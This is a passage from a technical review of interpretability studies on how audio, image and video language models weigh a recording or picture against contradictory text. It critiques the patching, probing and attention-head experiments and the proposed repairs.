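For each conflict, they ran the model twice. In the conflict run, the model received the recording, the false text and the question. The text-free run omitted the false text and kept everything else the same, including the answer options and output format. They scored each answer by its log-probability relative to the other options, then compared the margin between two answers in the text-free run, $M_{\text{free}}$, with the margin between the same answers in the conflict run, $M_{\text{conflict}}$. If $M_{\text{free}}$ is positive and $M_{\text{conflict}}$ is negative,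 adding the text reversed the model's preference.

The five models had 7 to 30 billion parameters, and each of the four tasks had 200 test conflicts. The everyday sounds, the vocal sounds and the seven emotions (in lines from the television series *Friends*) came from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and the spoken sentences came from Billa's ALME. The table gives averages over the models.

| Task | True text: correct | False text: followed recording | False text: followed text | No text: correct | Margin changed sign |
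|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 99.4% | 18.2% | 81.8% | 85.0% | 69.3% |
| Vocal sounds | 96.7% | 14.4% | 81.6% | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| Emotion | 98.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% | 48.9% | 56.6% |
| Spoken sentences | 97.1% | 34.4% | 65.6% | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| Average | 97.9% | 18.0% | 80.3% | 76.6% | 64.1% |

The rates behind these averages differed widely between models. Qwen3-Omni followed the recording in 46.0% of conflicts over everyday sounds and 48.0% over vocal sounds, compared with 2.0% and 1.5% for Voxtral-Small.

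Except on emotion, the models usually answered correctly without the false text, so they could extract and use the relevant fact. For emotion, the sign changes are weaker evidence of this ability. Kimi-Audio's margin changed sign in 70.5% of emotion conflicts, but the model named the right emotion in only 44.5% of clips without the text. The figures can differ because the margin compares only the correct emotion with the claimed one and ignores the other five. For example, if a fearful clip is paired with the claim that the speaker is sad, the margin without the text is positive whenever "fearful" scores higher than "sad", even if the model answers "angry".

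Without the text, a model that could not process sound would still prefer the recording's answer to the text's about half the time by chance. If it always followed the text when there was one, its margin would change sign on about 50% of items. Against this baseline, four of the five models scored between 50.5% and 59.0% on emotion.

The behavioural figures are also not quite consistent. On spoken sentences, which have two options, Qwen3-Omni answered 99.0% of questions correctly without the text and followed the false text in 75.0% of conflicts. At least 74% of its answers must therefore have switched from the correct option to the false one, but the reported share of sign changes is 55.0%. The answers and the margins probably come from different scoring procedures, so small differences between the columns may not be meaningful.

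### Copying states from the text-free run

Gao and colleagues next copied residual-stream states from the text-free run into the conflict run. Because the two prompts differ in length, the researchers matched positions by role: the recording, the question and its instructions, and the answer position. They used only conflicts where the model answered correctly without the text and incorrectly with it, and counted how often the patched model gave the recording's answer.

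Copying the answer-position state recovered that answer at an average rate of 0.81. Model averages ranged from 0.72 for Kimi-Audio to 0.85 for Voxtral-Small and Qwen3-Omni. Copying states at the recording's positions never recovered it, nor did copying states at the question and instructions.

Success at the answer position is partly guaranteed, as with any late patch there, because the models answered every selected item correctly without the text. The rate of only 0.50 for emotion, compared with 0.98 for everyday sounds, is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to the models being unreliable on emotion even without the text, but the selection should have removed the clips they got wrong. Perhaps the patches acted before the models had formed an answer. Multi-token labels could also lower the rate, because the patch directly changes only the first token and the model generates the rest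 with the false text still in its prompt.

The paper treats the patch's failure at the recording's positions as a negative control, and infers that the difference between the runs arises after perception. However, the recording comes before the text in its prompts, so under the causal mask the patch replaced each state with an identical copy and could not have changed anything. A further test, which varied the width of the patch within the recording, has the same problem. The inference may still be right, but these results do not support it.

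The failure at the question and instructions is meaningful because those positions come after the false text, so their states can differ between the runs. It seems to conflict with Banerjee and colleagues' attention knockouts, which suggested that a false claim reaches the answer position through the words of the question.

The two results are compatible if either route alone can carry the false text's influence to the answer position. After the question's states are cleaned, the answer position can still read the false text directly, and the question's words can still relay it when the direct route is blocked. The layer where the question's states were patched also matters, but Gao and colleagues don't name it. A patch in a very late layer would fail even if the question's words had been the only route, because the answer position would already have read them.

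### Following the text's influence through the layers

To find where the reversal happens, Gao and colleagues patched the answer position one layer at a time in all five models, on everyday and vocal sounds. The success rate rose in a band from the middle to the late layers, which they call the "commit window". When they copied states in the opposite direction, from the conflict run into the text-free run, the copied states began to spoil the right answer at about the same depth. The two transitions were 1.4 layers apart on average and at most 5.9.

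The depth of the rise suggests that the answer position takes on a definite answer fairly late. In Peng and Nuchged's study of tone of voice, patches at the answer position likewise shifted the answer in late layers (26 in a Qwen model, 25 in Phi-4) and had almost no effect in layer 1. They use layer 1 as a control to show that swapping states doesn't shift the answer by itself, but the control is weak because the answer position has had little chance to take up information about the recording by that layer.

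Gao and colleagues used a better control, copying the state from a different recording. When that recording had a different correct answer, the success rate stayed below 0.03 at every layer except one in Qwen3-Omni, where it reached 0.252 on vocal sounds. So the patch doesn't work merely by disturbing the model until it drops the text's answer.

They also drew source recordings at random and sorted the results by label. Their counts for three models and two tasks add up to 380 successes in 432 cases when the state came from another recording with the same answer, and none in 768 when it came from a recording with a different answer. The state from a clip of one person coughing could therefore correct the model's answer about another person's cough.

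This limits what the patch can show about the overruled evidence. The copied state seems to contain a finished answer, such as "cough", so the patch would work even if the false text had overwritten the recording's evidence there. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), a study of questions about relative position, similarly concludes that late states at the final token encode the decision about the answer.

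Patching only the attention output or only the feed-forward output of a layer recovered little. Gao and colleagues conclude that many layers contribute to the reversal. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because a residual-stream state contains everything earlier layers have added, while a component patch replaces only one layer's contribution.

They then traced the influence of the false text itself by patching its own positions. The figures are gains in the rate of answers that follow the recording:

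| Positions patched | Layer 0 | Layer 16 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Answer position | 0.000 | 0.071 | 1.000 |

Gao and colleagues describe a path from the text's positions in early layers to the answer position in later layers. Patching early and late layers this way would produce much the same outer columns in any model. Layer 16 is more interesting because neither patch had much effect there.

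By then, the text's influence may have moved to the words in between, which would fit the relay that Banerjee and colleagues propose. Or the answer position may already have had a copy while the original was still readable at the text's positions, so patching either one left the other intact. Patching both at once would distinguish these explanations. If the model still followed the text, the words in between must have been carrying the text's influence.

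Copying states from an unrelated item with a different label into the text's positions still produced the recording's answer at rates of 0.82 at layer 0 and 0.43 at layer 8. The copied states did not carry that answer, so it most likely came from the recording in the conflict run. In those cases, disrupting the false claim was enough for later layers to use the recording's evidence, which the model still had.

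### A probe that stops working

The paper's strongest claim about the overruled evidence rests on probing one model on one task, Qwen2-Audio on vocal sounds. Gao and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the recorded sound from six labels, one set on text-free runs and another on conflict runs. They also tested the text-free probes on conflict runs without retraining.

| Layers | Trained and tested on text-free runs | Trained and tested on conflict runs | Trained on text-free runs, tested on conflict runs |
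|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.792 |
| 8–15 | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.337 |
| 16–23 | 0.906 | 0.891 | 0.115 |
| 24–31 | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.087 |

The second column averages 0.886, almost the same as the first. The third falls to 0.087, about half the 0.167 expected from guessing if the six sounds were equally common. Gao and colleagues conclude that the text changes the direction in which the network represents the recording's answer for readout, but doesn't erase the answer.

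Signal loss alone doesn't explain a score below chance, because a probe that had lost its signal would score near chance. To score lower, the probe must be picking up something that points away from the right label, and the obvious candidate is the label the model is about to give. On this task, Qwen2-Audio gave the right label in 87.5% of text-free runs and 8.0% of conflict runs. A probe that predicted the model's upcoming answer would have the same accuracies, and the late-layer probe came close, with 90.3% and 8.7%.

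Under this alternative, the direction of the recording's evidence need not change at all. Suppose, with two labels for simplicity, that a state holds the evidence $e$ and the upcoming answer $o$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and that the probe learns the score

$$e + 2o$$

In text-free runs, $e$ and $o$ nearly always agree, so the probe does well without learning to ignore $o$. In a conflict with $e = +1$ and $o = -1$, the score is $-1$, which is wrong. But $e$ is still present in the same place, and a probe trained on conflict runs could learn to use it. El-Shangiti and colleagues found this kind of separation for counts in image models.

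The transferred probe's wrong answers would settle much of this, but the paper reports only its accuracy. If the probe predicted the text's label in about 92% of conflicts, as Qwen2-Audio did, it was decoding the upcoming answer. If its errors were spread over the other labels, a change of direction would be more likely.

One problem with the high score in conflict runs is that the paper doesn't specify which position the probed states came from. They can't have come from the recording's positions alone, because those states are the same in both runs and the probe would have transferred perfectly. The discussion implies that they came from the answer position, but then the probe's average of 0.878 over the first eight layers is odd, because the answer position starts with the same token for every recording and patching it had almost no effect before the middle layers.

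Averaging the states over the whole prompt would explain such a flat curve, but then we couldn't tell from the 0.89 whether the evidence had reached the answer position.

The second problem is the choice of false labels. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question with its correct answer and asked for a true statement and a false one that contradicts it. This procedure doesn't make the false labels random, so a probe that read only the text could have scored well above the 20% it could reach with random labels.

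A text-only run, with the false statement and no recording, would supply the missing baseline. Gao and colleagues define this run but report no probe results for it. They also don't describe how they split the data for training and testing. As it stands, the 0.89 is encouraging evidence that the sound remains decodable, but it comes from one model on one task.

Wang and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained classifiers on Qwen2-Audio's states to tell inputs with true text from inputs with false text. A support vector machine scored 48.2% in layer 1, about the same as guessing, and 93.4% in layer 16. A classifier normally needs information about both the recording and the description to tell whether they match, so the model had probably combined some information about the recording with the text by layer 16. GPT-4o's wording is again a reason for doubt, because a classifier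 might learn to spot false statements by their style. The prompt's only example of a false statement is a negation ("There are no people speaking").

### Outweighing or counteraction

For most conflicts outside emotion, the text-free runs show that the evidence reached the language model in a form it could use. The false text came after the recording, so it can't have erased the evidence from the model as a whole. The text could still have overwritten the evidence at later positions or kept it from reaching the answer position, and the doubts about the probe leave both possibilities open.

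The study can't show whether the text weakened the recording's contribution or only outweighed it. Either could make the margin fall, and patching in a finished answer doesn't distinguish between them.

Gao and colleagues did run one more condition that could help, with the same recording and true text, although they report only its accuracy. Suppose that true and false statements push equally hard in opposite directions. Adding the two margins then cancels the text's push and leaves twice the recording's contribution, so the share of that contribution which survives in the presence of text is

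$$k = \frac{M_{\text{true}} + M_{\text{conflict}}}{2\,M_{\text{free}}}$$

In the earlier worked example, the outweighed model would have margins of 4 with true text, −2 with false text and 1 without text, which gives $k = 1$. The counteracted model would have margins of 2.1 with true text and −1.9 with false text, which gives $k = 0.1$.

Wang and colleagues' confidence measurements are weak evidence that a recording keeps little of its weight when the text contradicts it. If the recording kept its full weight, a model should be more confident when the text agrees with it than when the text contradicts it. In Qwen2-Audio and another audio model, confidence was about as high with false text as with true text, and sometimes higher. However, confidence was measured as the probability of the top token, which hardly changes once a model is nearly certain. With two options, margins of 10 and 6 correspond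 to probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.998, so a large change in the margin could go unnoticed.

Tests on images suggest the opposite. Barua and colleagues added an interaction term to their additive formula, letting each source's weight depend on how strongly the other source favoured its own answer. Across four models, this improved the explained variance by at most 0.001. A rule that follows the more confident source did worse than the additive formula by 0.22 to 0.35. The image's contribution therefore didn't seem to shrink as the text's evidence grew, which supports outweighing.

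But this test would miss a fixed discount. If the presence of a passage halved the image's influence regardless of what the passage said, the formula would absorb the change into the image's weight and the interaction term would stay at zero. Nobody has published the equivalent analysis for Gao and colleagues' audio conflicts, so the result may not hold for them.

The flip test from the worked example directly separates outweighing from counteraction on audio. Ma and Lin's *Seeing What Should Be Heard* uses a similar design for sound and images. It takes two real clips that share a question but have different answers, and pairs each soundtrack with each clip's pictures to get four margins. They point out that swapping or removing one input at a time can't separate that input's own effect from an interaction. But both inputs are always present in their design, so it couldn't detect a fixed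 discount either.

To detect a fixed discount in the alarm example, a researcher would have to flip the recording both with the false description and without any description. If the flip changed the margin much less with the description, the researcher would still need a probe at the answer position to distinguish counteraction from partial overwriting.

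## How image and video models choose between sources

Image experiments can distinguish between some explanations that the audio experiments leave open. Researchers can change only whether the question asks about an image or its caption while keeping both the same, or edit one detail of a picture while keeping the question the same.

Some of these experiments point to competition between the two sources ("outweighing" in the earlier table), and others point to one source inhibiting the other ("counteraction"). A few suggest late arrival, meaning that evidence becomes usable only after the layers that would have used it.

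### An image against its caption

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* pairs images with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asks models to report either the image or the caption. It tests four models with 7 billion parameters on five sets of images.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often answered from the image when the question was about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL usually answered from the correct source, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of very small pictures, it answered only 34.5% and 31.4% of questions about the image correctly. Most errors across the study repeated the label from the other source.

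The researchers trained linear probes on these contradictory inputs, one for the image's label and one for the caption's. On Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, both probes were very accurate after the early layers, whichever source the question asked about. Each prompt listed five possible answers, including both labels. A probe using only the text could therefore narrow the image's label to four candidates and be right 25% of the time. The image probes were far more accurate than that, so the models had not lost the image's label.

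Another probe detected whether the image and caption agreed. Its accuracy rose through the network and approached 100% in the final layers. *Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025) also reports a linearly readable conflict signal in the middle layers of a LLaVA-OneVision model. The attention patterns associated with detecting a conflict and with resolving it diverged at different stages of the network. A model can apparently encode a contradiction and still answer from the wrong source.

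A label can be readable from a model's internal states without being prominent in them. To measure prominence, the caption study sorted the states into as many clusters as there were labels and checked how well the clusters matched the images and the captions. On CIFAR-100, Qwen's states grouped by caption even when the question was about the image. On Pascal VOC, they grouped by whichever source the question asked about. Across all models, image sets and questions, the difference between how well the last layer's clusters matched the images and how well they matched the captions correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.94).

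This correlation may be weak evidence about the cause. If the states came from the answer position, as in the study's later experiments, the model computes its answer directly from the last layer's state, so inputs that lead to the same answer would cluster together there in almost any model.

### Attention heads that favour one source

The researchers found the promotion and router heads by multiplying the output of one head at a time by factors from −10 to 10. They applied each factor at the answer position, on 100 contradictory pairs from Pascal VOC, and asked both questions for each pair. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy with one head's output multiplied by 10.

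| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, image question | Pascal VOC, caption question | CIFAR-10, image question | CIFAR-10, caption question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% | 44.5% | 98.1% |
| Image head | 96.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 90.5% |
| Caption head | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 99.3% |

Tests on Pascal VOC identified the heads, which had similar effects on most of the other datasets, so their role isn't specific to the objects in Pascal VOC. But even with the router head at ten times its normal strength, Qwen was wrong about more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, so much of its preference for the caption must come from something other than this head.

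The accuracy figures also can't show whether a "promotion" head raises one answer or lowers the other.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) studies questions that contain a false premise about an image. It uses path patching, which changes a component's influence along selected routes through the network, to separate heads that promote the false answer from heads that counteract it. Both groups exist in the same model, as would be expected if conflicting information competes inside it.

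### Feed-forward layers that amplify the text

Feed-forward networks also affect which source a model follows. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (ICML 2026) tests two models on a controlled set of images paired with contradictory statements. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of conflicts and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Logit-lens analysis showed that LLaVA's answer stabilized in the middle layers, while Qwen's leading answer switched abruptly in the late layers.

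The researchers then replaced the feed-forward outputs in the layers where each model settled on its answer. This flipped 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers but only 23.4% of LLaVA's. They attribute the gap to architecture, suggesting that the decision is concentrated in a few places in Qwen and spread more widely in LLaVA.

However, the two percentages are shares of very different numbers of text-following answers. Qwen followed the text in at most 19.3% of conflicts, and LLaVA in up to 90.8%. If the figures come from the same items, the replacement changed at most 14% of all Qwen's answers and may have changed as many as 21% of LLaVA's. Qwen's few text-following answers may also have been only slightly favored, which would make them easier to flip whatever the architecture.

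The study also found that these feed-forward outputs are necessary for following the text but not sufficient. They strengthen the text's answer only once contradictory text has activated it. Suppose a feed-forward layer doubles the support that "red" has received from the text. If the text has added 2 points, the layer adds another 2. Without such text, the layer has nothing to double, so it can't produce the answer "red" by itself.

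An amplifier like this gives the text more influence relative to the image without necessarily reducing the image's contribution, so the finding by itself is not evidence of inhibition.

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) found features that seem to help a model resist interference from written words. The experiment used the Stroop task, in which the model must name the ink colour of a colour word, such as "red" printed in blue. Each image contained two words. In InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu identified a group of features in layers 24 and 25 whose activity depended on conflict, and set them to zero.

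Ablating the features raised errors on mismatched second words from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it did not. Accuracy on matching second words hardly changed. The features may therefore inhibit the printed word. But damage to colour recognition would produce the same pattern, because reading the word gives the right answer when the word and ink match. The ablated model also sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests some broader damage.

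### Sound against video

Selvakumar and colleagues tested whether a model still represented sounds internally when its captions left them out. They tested it on 250 ordinary clips and 250 clips whose soundtracks they chose to be as unlike the video as possible. They used a language model to grade how accurately each caption described the sound, and its grades correlated with human ratings at 0.82.

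They applied the logit lens at the audio positions of Qwen2.5-Omni and found words for sound sources, such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese. The paper describes these layers as intermediate, but the meaningful words appeared mainly in the last five. Sounds were often readable there even when the caption left them out:

| Model | Sounds readable inside the model | Caption score for sound |
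|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

These figures come from clips with mismatched soundtracks. The first column measures how many of the real sounds appeared among the decoded words, while the grader for the second also took points off for invented sounds. The gap between the columns is probably real, but this difference in scoring may make it look larger than it is.

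These words also appear late, which matters because if a sound became usable only in the last five layers, the model would have little chance to carry it from the audio positions to the generated words. The sound may have been present earlier, though, in a form that the lens could not read.

Selvakumar and colleagues tested what the model used by asking it to describe what it heard while they blocked the generated words from attending to either the audio or the video, over nine layers at a time. On mismatched clips, blocking the audio in the final layers cut the score by up to half. The model was therefore using some of the soundtrack, even though almost none of the generated words' attention went to the audio after the first few layers.

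Blocking the video in the final layers raised the score for sound towards its level on ordinary clips. The effect was clearer in VideoLLaMA 2.1 and weaker in MiniCPM-o 2.6. Blocking the audio did not improve or harm Qwen's descriptions of the video, so the interference ran only from video to sound.

Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that vision actively suppresses audio. But blocking the video, like deleting contradictory text, would improve the output whether the video had weakened the audio's contribution or only outweighed it. A model that can't attend to a visible car may also stop describing an engine noise that isn't in the audio, which would raise the caption's score even if the model recognized sounds no better.

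In some cases, neither input may determine the answer. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* tests whether models can tell if a soundtrack matches a video. VideoLLaMA 2 scored near chance on yes-or-no questions in three training setups. The study traces the failure to late layers, around layer 25, where the model commits to a preferred answer pattern that depends only weakly on the inputs. A model that tends to answer "yes" could appear to favour video on any test where the video usually supports "yes".

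### Where the preference for video may come from

Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Omni's bias toward video comes from its training, since developers often build such models on top of vision-language models. They had Qwen2.5-Omni describe the audio of a video. For each word of the description, they gave the related vision-only model Qwen2.5-VL the same video and the preceding words, then checked how highly it ranked that word.

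For words about sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's word was also the top prediction of Qwen2.5-VL, which received no audio, 66.1% of the time, and was among its top three predictions 85.4% of the time. In one clip, the video showed a helicopter while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child talking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the sound of a helicopter as "clear and distinct", and Qwen2.5-VL predicted the same words. When Qwen2.5-Omni mentioned the child speaking, Qwen2.5-VL's predictions differed.

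The overlap is weaker evidence of visual bias than it seems, because half of the clips had their original soundtracks. A model that used the sound correctly would also write "dog" for a clip of a barking dog. Qwen2.5-VL was also given the words Qwen2.5-Omni had already written, so after a correct "a child", it could easily predict "speaking" without any sound.

The comparison also doesn't show that training on images caused the preference. InternOmni, which builds on the vision-language model InternVL, showed a similar overlap (70.6% first choices), which fits that explanation. But a direct test would train the same model on different mixtures of sound and video, and Selvakumar and colleagues present their account only as a possibility.

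### Pictures that contradict expectation

A model's own knowledge can also compete with a picture. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an ordinary picture and a copy edited to change the number of something, such as an ostrich's legs from two to three. The model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer after the edit.

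The earlier probes, which read counts from the answer position, often detected the true number before the model gave the expected one. When the model wrongly gave the expected count, the probe assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues included only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new photographs, and only peaks that came before the expected count permanently overtook the true one.

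A peak at any of several layers counted as a success, so the probe had several chances to identify the true number. An edited count is also often close to the usual one, so a rough estimate of leg count could sometimes favour three over two by accident. Running the same test on the ordinary pictures would show how often the probe detects a third leg that isn't there. In the remaining cases, the true count never passed this threshold, so information loss could still explain them.

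Zhou and colleagues then asked in which layers the edit began to influence the answer. For each pair, they measured how far the edit shifted the probe's margin between the true and expected counts, and how far it shifted the model's own margin. The two shifts were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23 of the smaller model, where a one-standard-deviation larger shift in the probe's margin went with an extra shift of 0.12 in the model's margin, compared with 0.88 in layers 24 to 35. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a LLaVA model, the relationship also became strong only in later layers.

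To test the effect directly, they copied the model's internal state at the answer position from its run on the edited picture into its run on the ordinary picture. The table shows how far this moved the smaller model's margin towards the true count.

| Where they copied the state | Average change in margin | Share of final effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 | 22% |
| In layer 27, after attention | 0.227 | 75% |
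| After layer 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| After the last layer | 0.301 | 100% |

The jump within layer 27 is more informative than the rise towards the last layer, because any model would show that rise. A copy made before attention leaves the image positions unchanged, so attention still draws on the ordinary picture. A copy made after attention includes whatever information attention has just moved from the edited picture to the answer position. Most of the usable evidence about the edit therefore seems to reach the answer position in layer 27 of 36.

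This is good evidence that the information arrives late, but lateness may not be why the model fails. Even after all the information had arrived, the edit moved the final margin by only 0.301 on average, which was almost never enough to change the answer. The information the probes detected earlier must also have been in a form that later layers hardly used.

### Asking for an object's usual colour

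*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found that five models tended to answer from the picture rather than from what they knew. They correctly named an object's usual colour in 92 to 96% of cases when the picture showed that colour, but in only 18 to 56% when it showed a different one, as with a blue strawberry. Perhaps the models relied less on their knowledge here than in the leg-counting test because a colour is much easier to see than an extra leg.

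For the internal experiments, the researchers kept only objects for which a model named both the picture's colour and the usual colour when asked for each. This left 73 to 212 examples per model.

Copying the entire answer-position state between the two questions' runs could switch the answer to either the picture's colour or the usual one. Copying first switched half of the answers to the picture's colour 3 to 19 layers earlier than it first switched half to the usual colour. Copying single heads could often bring in the picture's colour but almost never the usual one. The paper concludes that models answer from the picture by default and need a small group of heads, 2.5 to 4.8% of the total, to override it with knowledge.

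Zeroing these heads changed most answers about an object's usual colour to the colour in the picture, so the pictured colour must have been available all along. Some of these heads, mostly in late layers, directly changed the scores of the two colours. Earlier heads had little direct effect on those scores and instead controlled which information reached later layers. In two model families, the attention shift described earlier would both reduce the picture's influence and strengthen the competing answer.

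The paper also identified heads that opposed the copied answer and called them suppressing heads. Removing these had less effect, changing between 0.5% and 19.2% of answers about usual colours.

The search method may have exaggerated how little the picture's answer depends on particular heads. The researchers had looked for heads whose output changed with the question, which favours heads that carry out the override. They then repeated the search by changing the picture and keeping the question the same. Removing the heads found this way had quite different effects:

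| Model | Changed answers about the usual colour | Changed answers about the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In the first three models, answers about the picture now depended more on the removed heads than answers about the usual colour did. The paper notes that even 40.6% is well below the 68 to 96% of usual-colour answers that changed in the main experiment. That supports a difference in robustness, but "default" is too strong a word if removing a few heads can change two fifths of the answers.

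The original pattern extended beyond colours to a second set of implausible pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Zeroing the heads changed 38 to 59% of answers based on the model's knowledge and 4 to 14% of answers based on the picture. These samples were small, with 17 to 33 pictures per model.

### When a picture is understood too late

Paraselli and colleagues attribute some failures to the time a model needs to understand a picture. Each of their prompts makes a false statement about an entity, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", and then names the entity or shows a picture of it. They tested each model only on entities it could recognise and facts it could recall from both the name and the picture. The table shows how often models gave the artist they had learned in training when a statement named a different one.

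| Model | Artwork named | Artwork pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.6% | 37.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1% | 6.7% |

When the prompt gives a name, the false statement seems to stop the feed-forward layers from adding the learned fact, as described earlier. Paraselli and colleagues argue that this inhibition comes too late for pictures, because the states at the image positions take many layers to resemble the written name, and by then the feed-forward layers have already added the fact. Gemma-3-27B, the only model without a consistent gap between names and pictures, inhibited recall for both.

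They tested this explanation with back-patching, which copies states from a late layer into an earlier one at the same positions, so that the model processes them again. They ran the model without the false statement and saved its image states from the second half of the network, then inserted them into the first layer of a run with the statement. If the problem was timing, the picture's effect should now be closer to that of a name.

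In the three smaller models, the rate of the learned answer fell to near the rate for names, and the models mostly switched to the statement's answer. States from around the middle of the network were enough for this change in Gemma, while later ones were necessary in Ministral. Answers that matched neither source stayed rare in Qwen and Gemma until the last layer, but began to increase in Ministral from about layer 30.

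Besides changing the timing, back-patching gives early layers states they do not normally receive, and these layers may be worse at recalling facts from them. If so, the false statement would prevail without inhibiting anything. This alternative explanation is serious because ablating feed-forward layers at the image positions also moved answers towards the false statement.

Another experiment suggests that how closely the two mentions of an entity match matters more than how quickly the model recognises the entity. The researchers replaced the name in the false statement with a picture, writing "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". When the question used the same picture, models gave the learned answer less often than when the statement used the name. The effect was weaker when the question used a different picture of the same entity. Models take just as long to recognise an identical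 picture, but their internal states for it resemble those for the first picture from the start.

Asking models to reason in writing and name the entity before answering did not reliably help either, though this should give them a written name to connect with the statement. The gap between pictures and names remained at 27 percentage points in Qwen and 31 in Ministral. It fell to 16 in Gemma, but mainly because the learned answer became more common with names. These results show that naming the entity is not enough, but they don't rule out the timing explanation, because the fact could still have reached the answer from the image positions.

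### Inhibition, competition and late arrival

Several of these results fit more than one mechanism, and a single further measurement would often help to separate them.

| Result | Best-supported mechanism | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads favour the image or the caption | Competition | Record the two answers' scores separately |
| Feed-forward layers strengthen contradictory text | Competition | Change the image with and without the text, and compare the shifts in margin |
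| Zeroed features increase Stroop errors | Inhibition, tentatively | Test colour naming on patches without words |
| Blocking video improves descriptions of sound | Competition or inhibition | Change the soundtrack with and without the video |
| Evidence about an edited count enters in layer 27 | Late arrival | Copy the edited picture's states at the image positions, one layer at a time |
| A few heads produce the usual colour | Competition, with some inhibition through attention | Combine both questions with both versions of the picture |
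| A false statement blocks recall from a name | Inhibition | Already tested by blocking attention and restoring the feed-forward outputs |
| Late image states reduce recall from a picture | Late arrival, tentatively | Block the inserted states from attending to the false statement |

The best evidence of inhibition comes from the experiments on names, where attention to the false statement changed what later feed-forward layers contributed. But the inhibited information was a fact stored in the model's weights. None of the image and video experiments shows as directly that a caption reduces an image's contribution, or that a video reduces a soundtrack's. For images and text, the additive formula of Barua and colleagues is also better evidence for competition than for inhibition.

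Information can arrive late under either mechanism. When an image has been edited to change the number of legs, the new count reaches the answer position late but still competes with the expected number. When the image shows a landmark, the learned fact about it may instead survive because it arrives too late for the false statement to inhibit it.

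## Repairs and what they show about the cause

Each explanation of why the overruled evidence failed to decide the answer predicts which repairs should work:

| What happened to the evidence | Repair that should help | Repair that should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | A better encoder or projector, or a second look at the input, such as a closer crop of an image | Removing the text |
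| Unreadable | Training the language model to use it | Removing the text |
| Overwritten, or blocked by the text | Processing the recording again without the text | Rebalancing what remains at the affected position |
| Outweighed or counteracted | Giving the text less weight, or the recording more | A better encoder |

A successful repair is more informative than a failed one because it rules out any explanation under which the repair could not have worked. A repair may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong layer or intervened too strongly.

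### Back-patching

Cho and colleagues tried to strengthen the recording with back-patching, which Paraselli and colleagues also used on images. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the conflict input and save the states at all the recording's positions in a late layer, or in a window of three or five neighbouring layers.
2. Run the model again and replace the states at the same positions in an earlier layer with the saved ones.
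3. Let the remaining layers continue, so that they process the recording a second time from a more advanced starting point.
4. Compare the answer with the one from an ordinary run.

The idea is that audio states from late layers resemble the model's text states more closely than those from early layers do, so later positions might use them more easily. For each language and type of conflict, the researchers searched for the best pair of layers on 50 examples and tested it on 100 others. In Qwen2-Audio, copying the last layer into one of the first few often worked best.

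The table shows the change in the share of conflicts in which the model followed the recording, with the final share in brackets.

| Test | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voices, eight languages | +0.16 (0.46) | +0.07 (0.48) |
| Synthetic voices, English | +0.10 (0.40) | +0.03 (0.47) |
| Natural voices, eight languages | +0.13 (0.41) | +0.02 (0.46) |
| Natural voices, English | +0.05 (0.34) | +0.03 (0.50) |
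| Same pair of layers throughout, eight languages | +0.06 (0.37) | Not tested |
| Same pair of layers throughout, English | −0.04 (0.30) | Not tested |

In the main test, both models ended just below 0.5, about what random guessing would score, so the patch may only have disturbed them. Qwen2-Audio still scored 0.92 when the recording and transcript agreed, but this is a weak check, because a disturbance can flip a close decision without flipping one that both inputs support. The results from two other models are more reassuring, because SALMONN rose from 0.50 to 0.58 and Qwen3-Omni rose from 0.48 to 0.64 in English, whereas guessing would have kept them near 0.5. However, the paper doesn't say whether it tested these two models on fresh examples after choosing their layers. Copying in states from an unrelated recording would have been a better control.

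Even if the gains are real, they don't show that back-patching undid suppression. The recording appears to have come before the transcript in these tests, so the text had not altered the recording's states and the patch had nothing to restore in them. Patching gave later positions a more processed version of the recording, which could help whether the text had outweighed the evidence or the evidence had been hard to read.

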